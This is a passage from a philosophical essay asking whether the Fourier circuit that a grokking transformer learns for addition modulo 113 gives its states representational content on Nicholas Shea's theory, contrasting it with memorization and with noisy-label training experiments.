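For example, V holds of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, which match the numbers 1, 2 and 0, and 1 + 2 = 0 modulo 3. All nine cases work, so V mirrors addition modulo 3 perfectly. The construction needed only three distinct activations.

The same trick works for 113 states and a list of 12,769 triples. The memorizing network has 113 different embeddings, so it has a structure that mirrors addition, as do the untrained network and any 113 pebbles. Shea makes this point with the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London, which corresponded to the towns and rivers of India before the British surveyed the country.

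Worse, the same states mirror almost any other structure of the right size. With 113 states, we could have filled in the table for a version of addition in which 60 + 30 is 5, or paired the states with the numbers in a different order. If resemblance were enough for content, every collection of distinct states would represent every structure it could be matched with.

Allowing only natural relations would exclude arbitrary lists, but Shea thinks that requiring natural relations on both sides would exclude too much. He also thinks that any restriction needs a reason, and he finds one in what representations are supposed to explain, which is how a system manages to do what it does.

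### Rats and vervet monkeys

On Shea's theory, a correspondence gives states content only if the system exploits it. This requires later processing to be systematically sensitive to the relation between the states. The things the states correspond to, and the relation between those things, must matter to the system's task. The correspondence must also directly explain how the system performs that task.

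Shea's main example is the rat's sense of place. Each place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus, fires when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for nearby spots tend to activate one another, even though the cells aren't laid out like a map. Before a rat sets off, its place cells often fire in the order of the route it is about to take. Shea assumes, as a simplification, that the rat's brain goes through several such sequences and the rat follows the shortest one that leads to food. If so, its brain uses the links between cells as a substitute for distances on the ground, which explains how the rat finds a short route.

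Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes. We can define a relation among the three calls that mirrors this order, just as we defined V for the three activations. However, a monkey that hears the eagle call takes the action that suits eagles without comparing the call with the other two, so the relation makes no difference to what it does. Each call can still stand for its predator, because it tends to occur when that predator is near, but no relation between the calls stands for height.

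### The Fourier circuit

In the Fourier circuit, the vehicles are the embeddings of the two inputs and the later state that carries the angle of their sum. On each circle, the later state's angle equals the sum of the two embeddings' angles, which mirrors addition modulo 113. Unlike the table of activations above, this relation wasn't made up to fit. Anyone who knows where the circles are can measure the angles and check whether they add up, without consulting a list of sums.

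The neurons are sensitive to this relation. Shea requires a system to treat a relation the same way wherever it occurs, and the circuit does. For 100 + 50, 99 + 51 and 20 + 17, the angles add up to the same total, and the network gives the same answer. When a relation can hold to a greater or lesser extent, he also requires processing to respond to that extent, as the circuit's scores do.

Removing the combinations of neurons that carry the sum made the network worse than guessing, but it also removed the states themselves, so the result doesn't show that the correspondence explains the network's success. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, asks anyone who claims that a neural network exploits a correspondence to show that weakening the match between the relations, while leaving the other correspondences in place, makes the network do worse.

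The circuit's formula suggests a related test. On every circle, we could turn the point for 100 forward by the angle that corresponds to adding 10.5, and turn the point for 50 back by the same angle. The new points correspond to 110.5 and 39.5, which aren't among the 113 numbers, so a look-up table has no entry for them. Their angles still add up to the angle of 150, so 37 should still get the highest score. If the circuit passes, its answer must depend on how the points are related and not just on which two of the 113 inputs it received.

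Shea's remarks raise a doubt about whether this makes the circuit a structural representation. He describes how the brain could calculate an object's distance from the directions in which the two eyes point. The calculation uses a relation between two states, but its result stands for a distance, not for a relation between the directions. It relies on a fact of geometry without representing it, and the circuit could likewise rely on the fact that 100 + 50 is 37 without representing it. The output weights use only the state for the sum, and no later part of the network uses that state's relation to the two inputs.

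A toy car devised by Cummins is probably a closer comparison. The car steers with a pin that runs along a slit in a card, with the same bends as the track. The pin starts at the place on the card that matches the car's place on the track. As the wheels turn, they move the pin a matching distance along the slit, and its new position determines how the car steers. Shea counts this as exploiting the correspondence between the card and the track, at least if steering around the track is the car's task. He adds that it would not count if the car kept detecting where it was. In the circuit, the first number sets a starting place on the circle, the second sets how far to move, and the place reached determines the answer, since the network has no other way to detect the sum.

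The comparison supports a fairly modest claim about content, which is that the later state represents 37 as a place on a ring where adding means moving around it. It is doubtful that any state has the content "100 + 50 = 37".

Shared structure still helps with the 8,939 pairs that training leaves unchecked. The angles for 60 and 30 add up to the angle for 90, not the angle for 5, whether or not the checker has ever seen the pair. Kripke's sceptic could reply that the relation is "the angles add up, except for 60 and 30". But the circuit's weights treat 60 and 30 exactly as they treat other pairs. A general description of how the circuit works would not include the exception, and Shea suggests using such descriptions as one way to decide which relations a system is sensitive to.

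### What the memorizing network lacks

Two systems can turn the same inputs into the same outputs by different means. Shea contrasts a look-up table with an algorithm whose steps make sense given what its states represent. A memorizing network that worked like a table would respond to each pair separately, as the vervets respond to each call. Its states would stand in a relation that mirrors addition, because any 113 states do, but nothing in the network would respond to that relation.

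A defender of the memorizing network could define a better relation, V, from the network's behaviour. V holds of x, y and z whenever the network outputs z when given x and y, so the network respects it almost automatically. The psychologist Randy Gallistel accepts correspondences that depend in this way on how a system interprets its symbols. Shea rejects them as a general basis for content. He argues that a system can use a relation only if the relation exists independently of how later processing reacts. V consists of the network's outputs, so it can't also explain them. Even if such relations were allowed, V would match addition on the training pairs and almost nowhere else.

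Swaroop found traces of wave structure, so a real memorizing network may be less like a table than this. But on Shea's theory, such traces contribute to content only if the network uses them to get its answers right, and the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied didn't need the frequencies it later used while it was still memorizing.

On Shea's theory, a state without an exploited correspondence can still represent something by correlating with it, if the correlation helps to explain success. When the memorizing network is in its state for 37, the chance that the two numbers add up to 37 is about 30% over the whole table, versus less than 1% for a random pair. On the training pairs alone, it is 100%. But the state correlates about equally well with the pair being on the list of 34 training pairs. This brings back the choice between sums and lists that success-based theories face.

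### Whether memorized answers are a robust success

Shea's theory has its own success condition, since an exploited correspondence has to explain how a system performs a task function. An outcome is a task function only if the system produces it robustly and natural selection, survival or learning from feedback has made it a stable part of what the system does. Deliberate design can replace this history, but any resulting content then depends on the designer's mind.

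Both mechanisms meet the requirement about history, because training strengthens whatever produces the accepted answers, before and after grokking. Shea mentions that in neural network models, a correspondence can arise during the same training that makes its effects stable.

Robustness is harder to judge. Shea calls an outcome robust if the system produces it in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions, as when a squirrel gets nuts from a bird feeder despite the wind, a thin branch and a fall or two. The memorizing network gives the answer 37 to about 34 different training pairs. Shea wouldn't count inputs that differ too little, such as temperatures of 19.5°C and 20°C that trigger a thermostat in the same way. But 0 + 37 and 100 + 50 have no numbers in common, and a network that has memorized them can treat them as separate cases, so it seems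 to meet the requirement for a range of different inputs.

External conditions are relevant if they affect whether the system succeeds. For the network, the main condition that varies is which pair comes next. The memorizing network fails in about 70% of conditions if all 12,769 pairs count, but never fails if only the training pairs do. Shea remarks that the conditions in which an outcome is robust are usually the same as those in which it became stable, which favours counting only the training pairs.

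Shea also treats robustness as a matter of degree, and says that talk of representation explains less when robustness is low. The memorizing network therefore probably has a task function, though a weak one. If so, the network lacks structural content on Shea's theory because it doesn't exploit a correspondence with addition, not because it is unsuccessful.

### The 112 ways of reading the circle

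Even an exploited correspondence doesn't settle which number each state stands for. On the circle of frequency 14, the numbers 100, 50 and 37 are at places 44, 22 and 66. Somebody who saw only this circle could take the states to stand for 44, 22 and 66. This reading would work here, because 44 + 22 = 66, and it would work for every other sum too.

This reading multiplies every number by 14, and doubling them works equally well, as it did for the symbols in the addition table. Any multiplier from 1 to 112 works, so there are 112 ways to match the states to the numbers modulo 113, including the usual one. There are no others, because once we know which number the state for 1 stands for, addition determines the rest. Using several circles doesn't narrow the choice, since multiplying by a constant changes all their frequencies together and keeps the sums correct.

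Rats avoid this problem because each place cell is tied to a particular spot by firing when the rat is there. The links between cells then supply the distances. Inputs and outputs can similarly tie the network's states to particular symbols. The state at place 44 occurs when the symbol for 100 comes in, and the state at place 66 leads to the symbol for 37. This rules out reading the first state as the symbol for 44.

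However, this ties the states only to bare symbols, so a structural theorist needs the same outside help as a success theorist to connect the symbol for 100 with the number 100. The alternative is to accept that the content is partly indeterminate, which Shea allows when several correspondences explain a system's success equally well. The network's states would then represent places in a ring of 113, with no fact about which place is number 1, which seems reasonable for a network that only adds.

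More structure would remove the uncertainty. If the network also used the same states to multiply modulo 113, only the usual reading of the 112 would preserve both addition and multiplication. For example, the reading that multiplies every number by 14 turns 2 × 3 = 6 into 28 × 42 = 84, which is false because 28 × 42 is 46 modulo 113.

### Thermostats and causal links

Some philosophers doubt that exploiting a structure makes a state a representation. Facchin's *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* takes up the philosopher William Ramsey's demand that anyone who calls an inner state a representation explain what it does in the system that makes it function as one. A rifle's firing pin, for example, moves when someone pulls the trigger, but it is only a link in a chain of causes, not a representation.

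Facchin argues that simple detectors pass even the strictest tests for structural representation. The metal strip in a thermostat gets longer as the room gets hotter, so its lengths mirror temperatures. One reply is that the thermostat doesn't use the order of the lengths. We could match the lengths to different temperatures, and it would still work as long as each temperature had its own length and each length had the right effect. Facchin answers that every detector depends on at least a correspondence in time. If the room goes from cool to warm to hot, the strip has to go through the matching states in the same order, or the thermostat will malfunction.

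If this is enough for exploitation, the memorizing network exploits a correspondence too. When problems with the sums 37, 12 and 90 come up in that order, the states for those sums have to occur in the same order. But the network carries nothing over from one problem to the next, so no part of it responds to the order. A mismatch in the order is just a wrong answer to at least one problem. Shea's requirement of sensitivity to the relation excludes this case, much as it excludes the vervets' calls.

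Facchin's criticism applies more strongly to the Fourier circuit if we adopt Paweł Gładziejewski's account, which is Facchin's main target. That account also requires that a representation be usable without causal contact with what it represents, and that the system be able to detect the representation's errors. The network can't detect its own errors. The checker does this from outside, and only during training. On this account, the network would therefore have no structural representations, even after grokking.

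Shea separates representations from firing pins without those conditions, by asking whether mentioning content improves the explanation. For a rifle, an explanation in terms of content only repeats the causal one step by step. The same is true of a pure look-up table, where saying "it represents 100 and 50, so it answers 37" adds nothing to the fact that this entry leads to that output. For the Fourier circuit, saying that points stand for numbers and that turning means adding explains 12,769 answers at once. Someone could describe the circuit's mathematics without mentioning numbers modulo 113, but that description wouldn't explain why the answers are right.

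### Five meanings of "structural representation"

Artiga thinks that critics who count detectors as structural representations rely on the loosest meaning of the term. He distinguishes five meanings, each stricter than the last. The table shows how each one applies to a pure look-up table and to the Fourier circuit.

| Requirement added | Artiga's example | Look-up table | Fourier circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
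| A correspondence helps explain why each state occurs at the right time | A cell in a cricket's ear that responds to bats | Yes, for stored pairs | Yes |
| The system uses relations between states | A bee that has linked a colour with nectar | No | Yes |
| A component responds to those relations | Neurons that detect when other neurons fire together | No | Yes |
| The system performs various mathematical operations on the states | An animal that compares a remembered view with the present one | No | Unclear |
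| The system can use the states without current input from their subject | A rat that plans a route | No | No |

The fourth entry for the circuit is unclear because its neurons perform several operations, and only one of these, adding angles, mirrors an operation the network's task requires.

Artiga also criticizes the stricter meanings, because structural correspondences occur even in simple detectors, which few people regard as clear cases of representation. The rat's map may therefore be such a convincing case because of other features, such as the rat's ability to plan a route in advance. Grokking seems to support him in one respect, since both networks have some correspondence with addition but differ in how they use it.

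Use without the right correspondence wouldn't be enough either. Suppose someone placed the 113 numbers at random around the circles and left the neurons as they were. The neurons would be just as sensitive to angles, but most of the answers would be wrong. Artiga accepts that correspondences help to explain success, but questions whether they are what makes a state a representation. He sets aside the question of what gives a representation its content. An exploited correspondence could still determine what a state is about, even if something else made it a representation.

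He also doubts that the stricter requirements belong together in nature. Body clocks, for example, are detectors that can keep time for days without any light. The Fourier circuit is another mixed case, because it responds to relations between its states but can't use them unless it is given a problem. Such cases are a difficulty for philosophers who want a single kind called "structural representation". They matter less for Shea's theory of content, which doesn't require planning or a variety of operations.

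### Testing the theory on language models

Williams applies Shea's conditions to language models, where researchers have found many correspondences with the world. In some models, for instance, the more alike two colours are, the more alike the states produced by their names tend to be. Williams argues that this doesn't show that the models represent colours. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so the states might correspond to patterns in the text, and to colours only as a side effect.

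Williams asks two questions to find out whether a model exploits a correspondence. The first is whether the model's processing is sensitive to the relation between its states, and the second is whether its success depends on how well that relation matches the world. One experiment gives some evidence of sensitivity. Adding a list of numbers to a model's internal state turned the answer "Poland" into "Warsaw", and adding the same list turned "China" into "Beijing". But the change had no effect in 37% of cases.

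Another experiment tested whether success depends on a correspondence with geography. Researchers moved a model's state for a city away from the values that matched the city's real latitude and longitude, and the model became worse at naming the city's country. Williams finds this suggestive but incomplete. The researchers didn't compare this effect with the effect of disturbing a correspondence with patterns in the text. They also measured success by whether the answers were true, although the models were trained only to predict text.

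Like Shea, Williams identifies a system's task from its training history. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but people kept naming Warsaw as the capital for a while. For a model trained only to predict the next piece of text, answering "Warsaw" would still be a success. If people had also trained the model by rating its answers for honesty and helpfulness, its task could include getting the facts right, in which case "Warsaw" would be a failure.

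Williams proposes a test in which we adjust a model's states to fit either the facts or the patterns in the text more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. The test works only where the facts and the patterns differ. For example, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so a model's states could fit one pairing better than the other.

Like a model trained only on text, the addition network receives symbols and succeeds by producing the accepted symbol. One could also ask whether its circles correspond to numbers or only to the pattern of symbols in the table. Williams's test can't settle this, because the complete table of symbols matches addition modulo 113 perfectly. Any adjustment that improved the fit with one would improve the fit with the other equally.

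## When content would appear during training

The table applies four views to five moments in the training run that Nanda and colleagues analysed, to show when the state that produces the answer 37 would first mean that the sum is 37. On the two success-based views, content depends on right answers, either to the training pairs that the checker sees or to every pair. On the two structural views, content depends on a correspondence with addition. One requires only that the correspondence exist, while the other follows Shea in requiring that it also help the network get its answers.

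| Epoch | Success on checked answers | Success on all pairs | Bare correspondence | Exploited correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random weights) | No | No | Yes | No |
| 1,400 (training pairs learned) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| About 5,000 (circuit growing) | Yes | No | Yes | In part |
| 9,400 (cleanup about to start) | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Yes |
| 14,000 (cleanup over) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

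The column for bare correspondence never changes, because this view requires only that the network have 113 different embeddings, and even an untrained network does. Bare correspondence therefore can't be used to tell when content appears during training.

The untrained network should get about 34 of its 3,830 training pairs right by chance, and about 113 of the pairs in the whole table. Shea excludes successes like these because a lucky result creates no function unless something systematic explains it.

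The entries for checked answers assume that a success theorist has some way to rule out the rival content, which is that the pair belongs to a certain list. Otherwise the state for 37 would be about the list at all four later dates. The verdicts for all pairs depend on the held-out pairs. At epoch 1,400 the network gets about 30% of the pairs in the whole table right, nearly all of them training pairs, and it improves little before cleanup begins.

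The "no" for an exploited correspondence at epoch 1,400 is consistent with the traces of waves that Swaroop found in memorizing networks, since a network may contain information it doesn't use. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

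### Two mechanisms behind one answer

Around epoch 5,000, memory and the Fourier circuit both raise the score of 37 for 100 + 50. The two-table simulation by Varma and colleagues helps to separate their contributions. Suppose that the circuit and memory together always give the right answer to a training pair 14 points, while every other answer gets none. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, in which each extra point multiplies an answer's odds against any other by about 2.7, then gives these figures as the circuit takes over:

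| Points from the circuit | Points from memory | Training loss | Training loss without the circuit | Held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 | Wrong |
| 4 | 10 | 0.00009 | 0.005 | Wrong |
| 6 | 8 | 0.00009 | 0.037 | Wrong |
| 8 | 6 | 0.00009 | 0.245 | Right |
| 14 | 0 | 0.00009 | 4.73 | Right |

Training loss stays flat throughout, while the loss without the circuit rises, as excluded loss does in the real network. But removing the circuit doesn't make any training answer wrong until memory is completely gone. If the circuit's states got content only by determining whether the network answered training pairs correctly, they would get it only at the end, after the network had started to solve new problems.

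That seems too strict. If two pillars hold up a roof that either could hold up alone, both still help explain why it stays up. The circuit also lowers the loss as soon as it contributes anything, and training responds to the loss, not to whether the top answer is right. Shea's account of learning allows for this kind of feedback. An animal that already gets some juice for an action may adjust the action to get more, and the larger amount then helps explain why it acts as it does.

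On the exploited view, content can therefore appear thousands of epochs before the jump in accuracy, because the network's low loss on training pairs already depends increasingly on angles that add up. Real training answers may come to depend on the circuit sooner than the simulation suggests, because excluded loss levels off during cleanup, after most of its rise. Cleanup mainly removes the memorized solution that competes with the circuit.

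Suppose that at epoch 5,000 the network answers 37 to the held-out pair 60 + 30. The circuit at least roughly favours 90, but memory outweighs it. If the circuit's state already has content, the network represents the sum correctly but still gives the wrong answer.

Something similar happens in language models, which Beckmann and Queloz compare to a huge committee whose members work mostly in isolation. They cite research on syllogisms in which mechanisms that respond to the subject matter outweigh a circuit that follows logical form. It is valid to argue that apples are institutions because they are "vegetations" and vegetations are institutions, but the model is less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one that apples are fruits. Beckmann and Queloz think such mixtures of mechanisms make it harder to say that a model understands, and harder to trust it. They don't conclude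 that the logical circuit is absent or inactive when it is outweighed.

### By degrees or at a threshold

The most obvious threshold for content, the point where the circuit overtakes memory and held-out answers become right, depends on memory as much as on the circuit. In the simulation, deleting memory when the circuit supplies only 4 points would immediately make every held-out answer right, without any change to the circuit. It would be strange if deleting something else gave the circuit's states their content. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen, though they could follow the circuit's growth in hindsight.

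A lower threshold requires only that the circuit do some useful work. Shea discusses children who learn the count words by rote. Reciting "one, two, three" gives a child a sequence in the same order as the numbers, which the child can later draw on, but the order contributes to content only when the child uses it for something. Similarly, if embeddings lay on circles but no later part of the network responded to their angles, the angles would not yet contribute to content. The circuit at epoch 5,000 meets this threshold because its angles already help with the training pairs.

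Past this lower threshold, much develops gradually. The circles are still rough in the middle period, because the embeddings concentrate sharply on a few frequencies only during cleanup. Shea doesn't require an exact match, though. If the link between two of a rat's place cells corresponds to a distance of 1 cm, and the two spots are roughly 1 cm apart, the link can still explain why the rat picks a nearly optimal route. A rough circle could likewise explain a modest reduction in loss.

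The states' content may also be vague at first. On Shea's theory, a content should be only as precise as the match that contributed to success. On the circle for frequency 14, 37 sits between 29 and 45. A noisy state there might mean only that the sum is one of several numbers in that part of the circle. As the noise falls and the other circles improve, the content could narrow to 37.

How much a content explains is also a matter of degree. Shea thinks that a thermostat may represent temperature, because its makers designed it to keep a room's temperature steady and it does so fairly robustly. But saying so adds little to a plain description of its causes and effects. The half-formed circuit is probably similar. It has some content, but this content explains only why the loss on training pairs is a little lower than memorization alone would make it. Once the circuit also determines the answers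 to 8,939 held-out pairs, the same kind of content explains far more. The content would then have appeared some time before the jump in accuracy, and the jump would be an increase in how much it explains.

In earlier work on neural networks, Shea argued that content can develop together with its vehicle. Training caused clusters to form among a network's activations, and the clusters came to represent properties of the samples that had produced them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had found this sort of link puzzling. People usually get the concept of a doorknob from doorknobs, but if content depends only on the present state of the brain, a lucky knock on the head should produce the concept just as well. Shea sees no puzzle, because the learning that shapes the vehicle also helps give it content, so the knock on the head would not be enough by itself.

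### Whether training selects the circuit for adding

If content depends on past learning, it matters what that learning favoured. By epoch 1,400 the network already answers the training pairs correctly from memory, and the main further advantage of the circuit is that it uses smaller weights. Perhaps training keeps the circuit because its weights are small, and its ability to add is a side effect.

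Freeborn's account of learning in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* seems to support this. Networks tend to find a patchwork of separate solutions first, because training improves them by small local steps. Once the patchwork fits the training data, the loss provides little or no pressure to reorganize it. The network moves to a simpler solution only if something else, such as weight decay, pushes it there and the subject has a simple regularity.

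For this network, however, the loss never quite reaches zero, so the feedback never stops. Weight decay also does not by itself favour any mechanism, because it shrinks every weight. With the settings that Nanda and colleagues used, it removes 0.1% of each weight at every epoch. Without feedback to maintain it, a weight would halve in about 700 epochs and shrink to about 1/3,000 of its size over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. The circuit grows during this period, so the feedback on answers must be strengthening it faster than weight decay shrinks it.

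Suppose an employer has two equally accurate bookkeepers and keeps the cheaper one. The lower wage explains why that bookkeeper stayed and the other left, but accuracy is part of the explanation too, because the employer would have dismissed an inaccurate bookkeeper at any wage. In the network, the circuit's efficiency also depends on its method. The circuit is efficient because it uses the same few circles for every pair, which works only because the accepted answers are sums.

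This doesn't yet show that training selects the circuit because it adds, rather than because it gives the accepted answers to 3,830 pairs. The same feedback on the same answers also reinforces memorization. If a state's content depended directly on what training selected it for, the two mechanisms would therefore have the same content, and in both cases it would still be unclear whether that content was about sums or a list of accepted answers.

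Shea avoids this result by assigning functions to the outputs of a whole system. If a component persists only because it helps the whole system, that does not give it a task function of its own. The network's function is to give the accepted answers, whichever mechanism produces them. The circuit's states get their content from helping to perform that function by standing in relations that match addition, so we can assign them this content without showing that training selected the circuit for adding.

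The theory still requires feedback, not just persistence. In Shea's examples, a small stone may stay in place on a river bed because it holds a larger stone above it, and a leaking gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it. The stone stays and the leak continues because of their effects, but Shea doesn't count these effects as the kind of function that supports representation. A circuit that survived only because weight decay happened to affect it less would be more like the stone.

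The dates in the table hardly change if content requires a history. Feedback adjusts the weights at every epoch, and Shea allows that in some kinds of learning a single past episode can explain what a system is disposed to do now. So the circuit's contribution to the answers could become part of its history almost as soon as that contribution began.

### A copy without a history

Suppose a random-number generator fills in the more than 200,000 weights of a new network and, by coincidence, produces the same weights as the trained one. The new network answers 37 to 100 + 50 and does just as well as the trained one on the rest of the table, but no checker has ever assessed its answers. An ordinary copy of the trained network's file is different, because the original's training explains why the copy has those weights.

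In Donald Davidson's Swampman, the best-known example of this kind, lightning strikes a swamp and creates a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person, with no past. *The Concept of Representation in ML* applies the example to language models, which also have no evolutionary past, and points out that on Shea's theory learning can provide a history instead. The accidental network has neither an evolutionary past nor a history of learning.

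Shea accepts that such systems have no content at first. He imagines two monkeys created by lightning. The first reaches for any grape it sees, and the second always reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. He argues that when they are first created, there is no substantial sense in which one monkey gets it right and the other gets it wrong. That changes after the first monkey has caught some grapes, since it now keeps reaching for them partly because doing so has worked.

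Some readers will feel that the second monkey is missing the grapes from the start, but that feeling has less support in the case of addition. Suppose a second accidental network differs from the first only in its output weights, which shift every answer 16 places further along, so it answers 53 to 100 + 50. All its answers are correct if we read each symbol as the number 16 higher than usual. The symbols 100, 50 and 53 then stand for 3, 66 and 69, and 3 + 66 is 69. Nothing inside the two networks makes 37 right and 53 wrong, but a checker that accepted 37 and rejected 53 would.

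A structural theorist who doesn't require a history could still say that the states in both networks represent places on a ring. This view has some appeal because the circuit's geometry explains the copy's answers as well as the original's. On Shea's theory, only the original's states have content, although the two networks work in the same way. His defence is that content is supposed to explain success and failure, and the copy has nothing to succeed at yet.

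The copy could soon acquire a history of success if someone started to train it. Its loss is already so close to zero that the feedback would have almost nothing to correct. With weight decay, however, the circuit would weaken slightly at each epoch and the feedback would restore it, so before long the circuit would still be there because its answers were right. Without weight decay, the copy would still answer correctly, but its weights would barely change, and it is less clear that its past successes would explain anything about the network.

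People could also use the copy to do sums. Shea mentions that someone could make a glow worm into a light-sensitive switch for the heating, which would give it a function it didn't evolve to have. The copy would get a function in the same way, but any resulting content would depend on what its users had in mind.

The four views in the table therefore give mixed results for the accidental copy. It has no success on checked answers, because nobody has checked any. It succeeds on all pairs if arithmetic itself sets the standard and the symbols have their usual meaning. It has a bare correspondence, as everything does. Whether it exploits a correspondence depends on whether exploitation requires a task. The trained network never exploits a correspondence without having a task, because it has had one since its first epoch.

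### The same content, better understood

Alternatively, grokking may change how well the network understands addition without changing what the state for 37 means. At both epoch 1,400 and epoch 14,000, that state would mean that the sum is 37.

Beckmann and Queloz describe the change as a gain in understanding. They distinguish three kinds of understanding: connecting different appearances of the same thing, connecting things into facts, and finding a principle that connects many facts. They call the last "principled understanding", and their main example is the change from memorized facts to a rule in modular addition. They argue that the circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. For example, it relies on true geometry and covers new cases as well as old ones. They add that this understanding is "crystallized", since it stays fixed once training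 ends and doesn't include the ability to work out a new rule on the spot.

A memorized item can be a fact only if it already has content, so this description seems to imply that the early network represents sums. Freeborn's comparison of three students has a similar implication. The first memorizes that 7 + 5 is 12 and 13 + 9 is 22, but learns nothing from this about 8 + 5. The second knows how to carry and can add any two numbers. The third can also explain why carrying works. The first student understands the least, but surely believes that 7 + 5 is 12.

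Freeborn also borrows the term "monstrous" from the philosopher of science Ioannis Votsis, who uses it for theories whose parts don't support one another. On this account, the memorizing network's model of addition is close to monstrous, because success on one pair is no reason to expect success on another. But each claim in a monstrous theory can still be true or false.

On the conditions for representation that Millière and Buckner take from mainstream theories, a state has to carry information about a feature and affect behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and the system has to be able to misrepresent the feature. At epoch 1,400, the state for 37 meets these conditions both for having the sum 37 and for being on the list of training pairs, so they don't settle which feature it represents. Millière and Buckner conclude only that the memorizing phase fits the sceptical view of language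 models as giant look-up tables, while the later phases show that transformers can also learn general rules.

The comparison with a student has a weakness, because the network has no exposure to its symbols before training. A pupil who memorizes an addition table already knows what "seven" and "twelve" mean from counting things and talking about them, so "7 + 5 = 12" can be about numbers even when the pupil recites it without thinking.

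A closer comparison would be a pupil who memorizes a table of unfamiliar signs without knowing that they are numerals. If asked what an entry means, the pupil could say only which sign goes with which pair. Suppose the pupil later notices that each row is the row above shifted by one, and starts filling in missing entries. The pupil's better understanding of the table brings new content with it, because the pupil has also learned something about what the signs stand for, namely that they follow one another in a ring.

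The two descriptions of the network disagree about its early mistakes. If only its understanding changes, then its answer of 37 to 60 + 30 at epoch 1,400 is already a false claim about a sum, but not if its content changes. To decide between them, we need to know whether anything besides the accepted answers to the training pairs ties the symbol 37 to its place among the numbers at epoch 1,400.

Counting gives an ordinary pupil's number states a use that depends on the order of the numbers. Researchers could give a network a similar ability by first teaching it to name the next number, so that it answers 38 when given 37. It might memorize these answers too, but there are only 113 of them, so researchers could test them all, leaving no untested cases on which rival rules could differ. The network could then memorize its 3,830 sums. Suppose the state it reached by recalling the answer to 100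 + 50 also led it to 38 when it had to name the next number. That state would have a use that depends on where 37 comes in the ring, and there would be a good case for saying that it had numerical content before grokking. Grokking would add an understanding of how sums fit together. If the recalled state could only produce the symbol 37, this argument for earlier content would fail.

The network that Nanda and colleagues trained had only one task, so it had no separate practice, such as counting, to tie its symbols to numbers. The mistakes of similar memorizing networks also fit a stored list of answers better than a noisy attempt at addition. This network is therefore probably better described as gaining both content and understanding, beginning while its answers to new problems were still mostly wrong.

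## Training experiments in which success and structure come apart

In ordinary grokking, the Fourier circuit grows and the network then starts to get held-out pairs right, so success on the whole table changes along with structure. Researchers have weakened this link in other networks by giving them false answers to learn, by taking training pairs away after a network could already add, and by supplying part of the structure in advance.

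### When the checker is wrong

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 97. They used half the addition table, about 4,700 pairs, and replaced 35% of the answers with random numbers. If the training data gave 5 for 60 + 30, for example, the correct answer, 90, would be counted as an error. The results depended on weight decay.

| Weight decay | Agreement with the training list | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Answer to a pair with a false entry |
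|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close to 100% | Close to 100% | The false entry |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Close to 100% | Sometimes the false entry, sometimes the sum |
| 15 | About 65% | About 100% | The sum |

Without weight decay, the networks memorized the false entries and still learned to add. With strong weight decay, they first fitted the whole list and then stopped reproducing the false entries, so their agreement with the list dropped suddenly. They then gave the correct sum even for pairs where the checker had rejected that sum throughout training. With too many false entries or too few training pairs, however, the networks memorized the list and did no better than chance on everything else.

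In the networks trained without weight decay, Doshi and colleagues could distinguish the neurons that supported generalization from those that memorized the false entries. Some neurons had weights concentrated on a single frequency, as in the Fourier circuit, and others did not. Removing the least concentrated neurons first made the networks forget the false entries but left their held-out accuracy high. When the most concentrated neurons were removed first, held-out accuracy fell while the false entries stayed memorized. For a pair with a false entry, the network's scores had two peaks, one at the sum and one at the false entry, and weight decay affected which was higher.

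The list gives 5 for about 49 training pairs, of which about 32 add up to 5 and 17 do not. About 17 other training pairs add up to 5 but are listed with a different answer. If content is the exact condition under which the checker accepts the answer, as Ramsey's wording suggests, then the state for 5 in a network that has learned both means that the pair adds up to 5, with about 17 exceptions in each direction. On this reading, the answer 5 to 60 + 30 is true.

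Blackburn's version of the theory gives a more sensible result. The answer 5 typically succeeds because the numbers add up to 5, so 5 means that they add up to 5, and answering 5 to 60 + 30 is a mistake that the checker happens to accept. Nanay's appeal to chance supports the same reading, since the checker accepts 5 about 65% of the time when the numbers add up to 5 and about 0.4% of the time when they don't.

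On a structural theory, the circuit's state for 60 + 30 is at the place for 90 whether or not the list gives 90 as the answer. Without weight decay, the memorizing neurons then change the answer to 5, so the network represents the sum correctly but gives a false answer that the checker accepts. With strong weight decay, the network gives the true answer and the checker rejects it. A success theorist can agree about both cases only if content depends on what usually explains success, not on whether the checker accepts the answer for each pair.

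Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, went much further. They trained networks on half the table for addition modulo 113 and, in the hardest case, made 80% of those entries false. In that case the sum was the accepted answer for one training pair in five, but it was still 28 times as likely to be accepted as any particular wrong number.

These networks often got held-out pairs wrong. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, the reduced network got almost all of them right. The discarded frequencies contained most of what the network needed to reproduce the false entries.

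So the full network contained a structure that matched addition almost perfectly, but most of its success with the checker didn't come from that structure. This makes Shea's theory hard to apply, because an exploited correspondence has to help explain how the system performs its task. The circuit helped with roughly 1,300 true entries, but for the other 5,100 it pushed the network away from the answer the checker counted as correct. The circuit's states have some claim to represent sums, but a weaker one than the reduced network's near-perfect accuracy suggests.

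Liu and Lu also found adding and memorizing mixed in the same neurons, whereas Doshi and colleagues could assign them to different neurons. The difference may come from the activation function, since Liu and Lu mainly used ReLU and Doshi and colleagues mainly used squaring. Where the two are mixed, the vehicle of the sum has to be one component of the pattern across all the neurons rather than a particular group of them.

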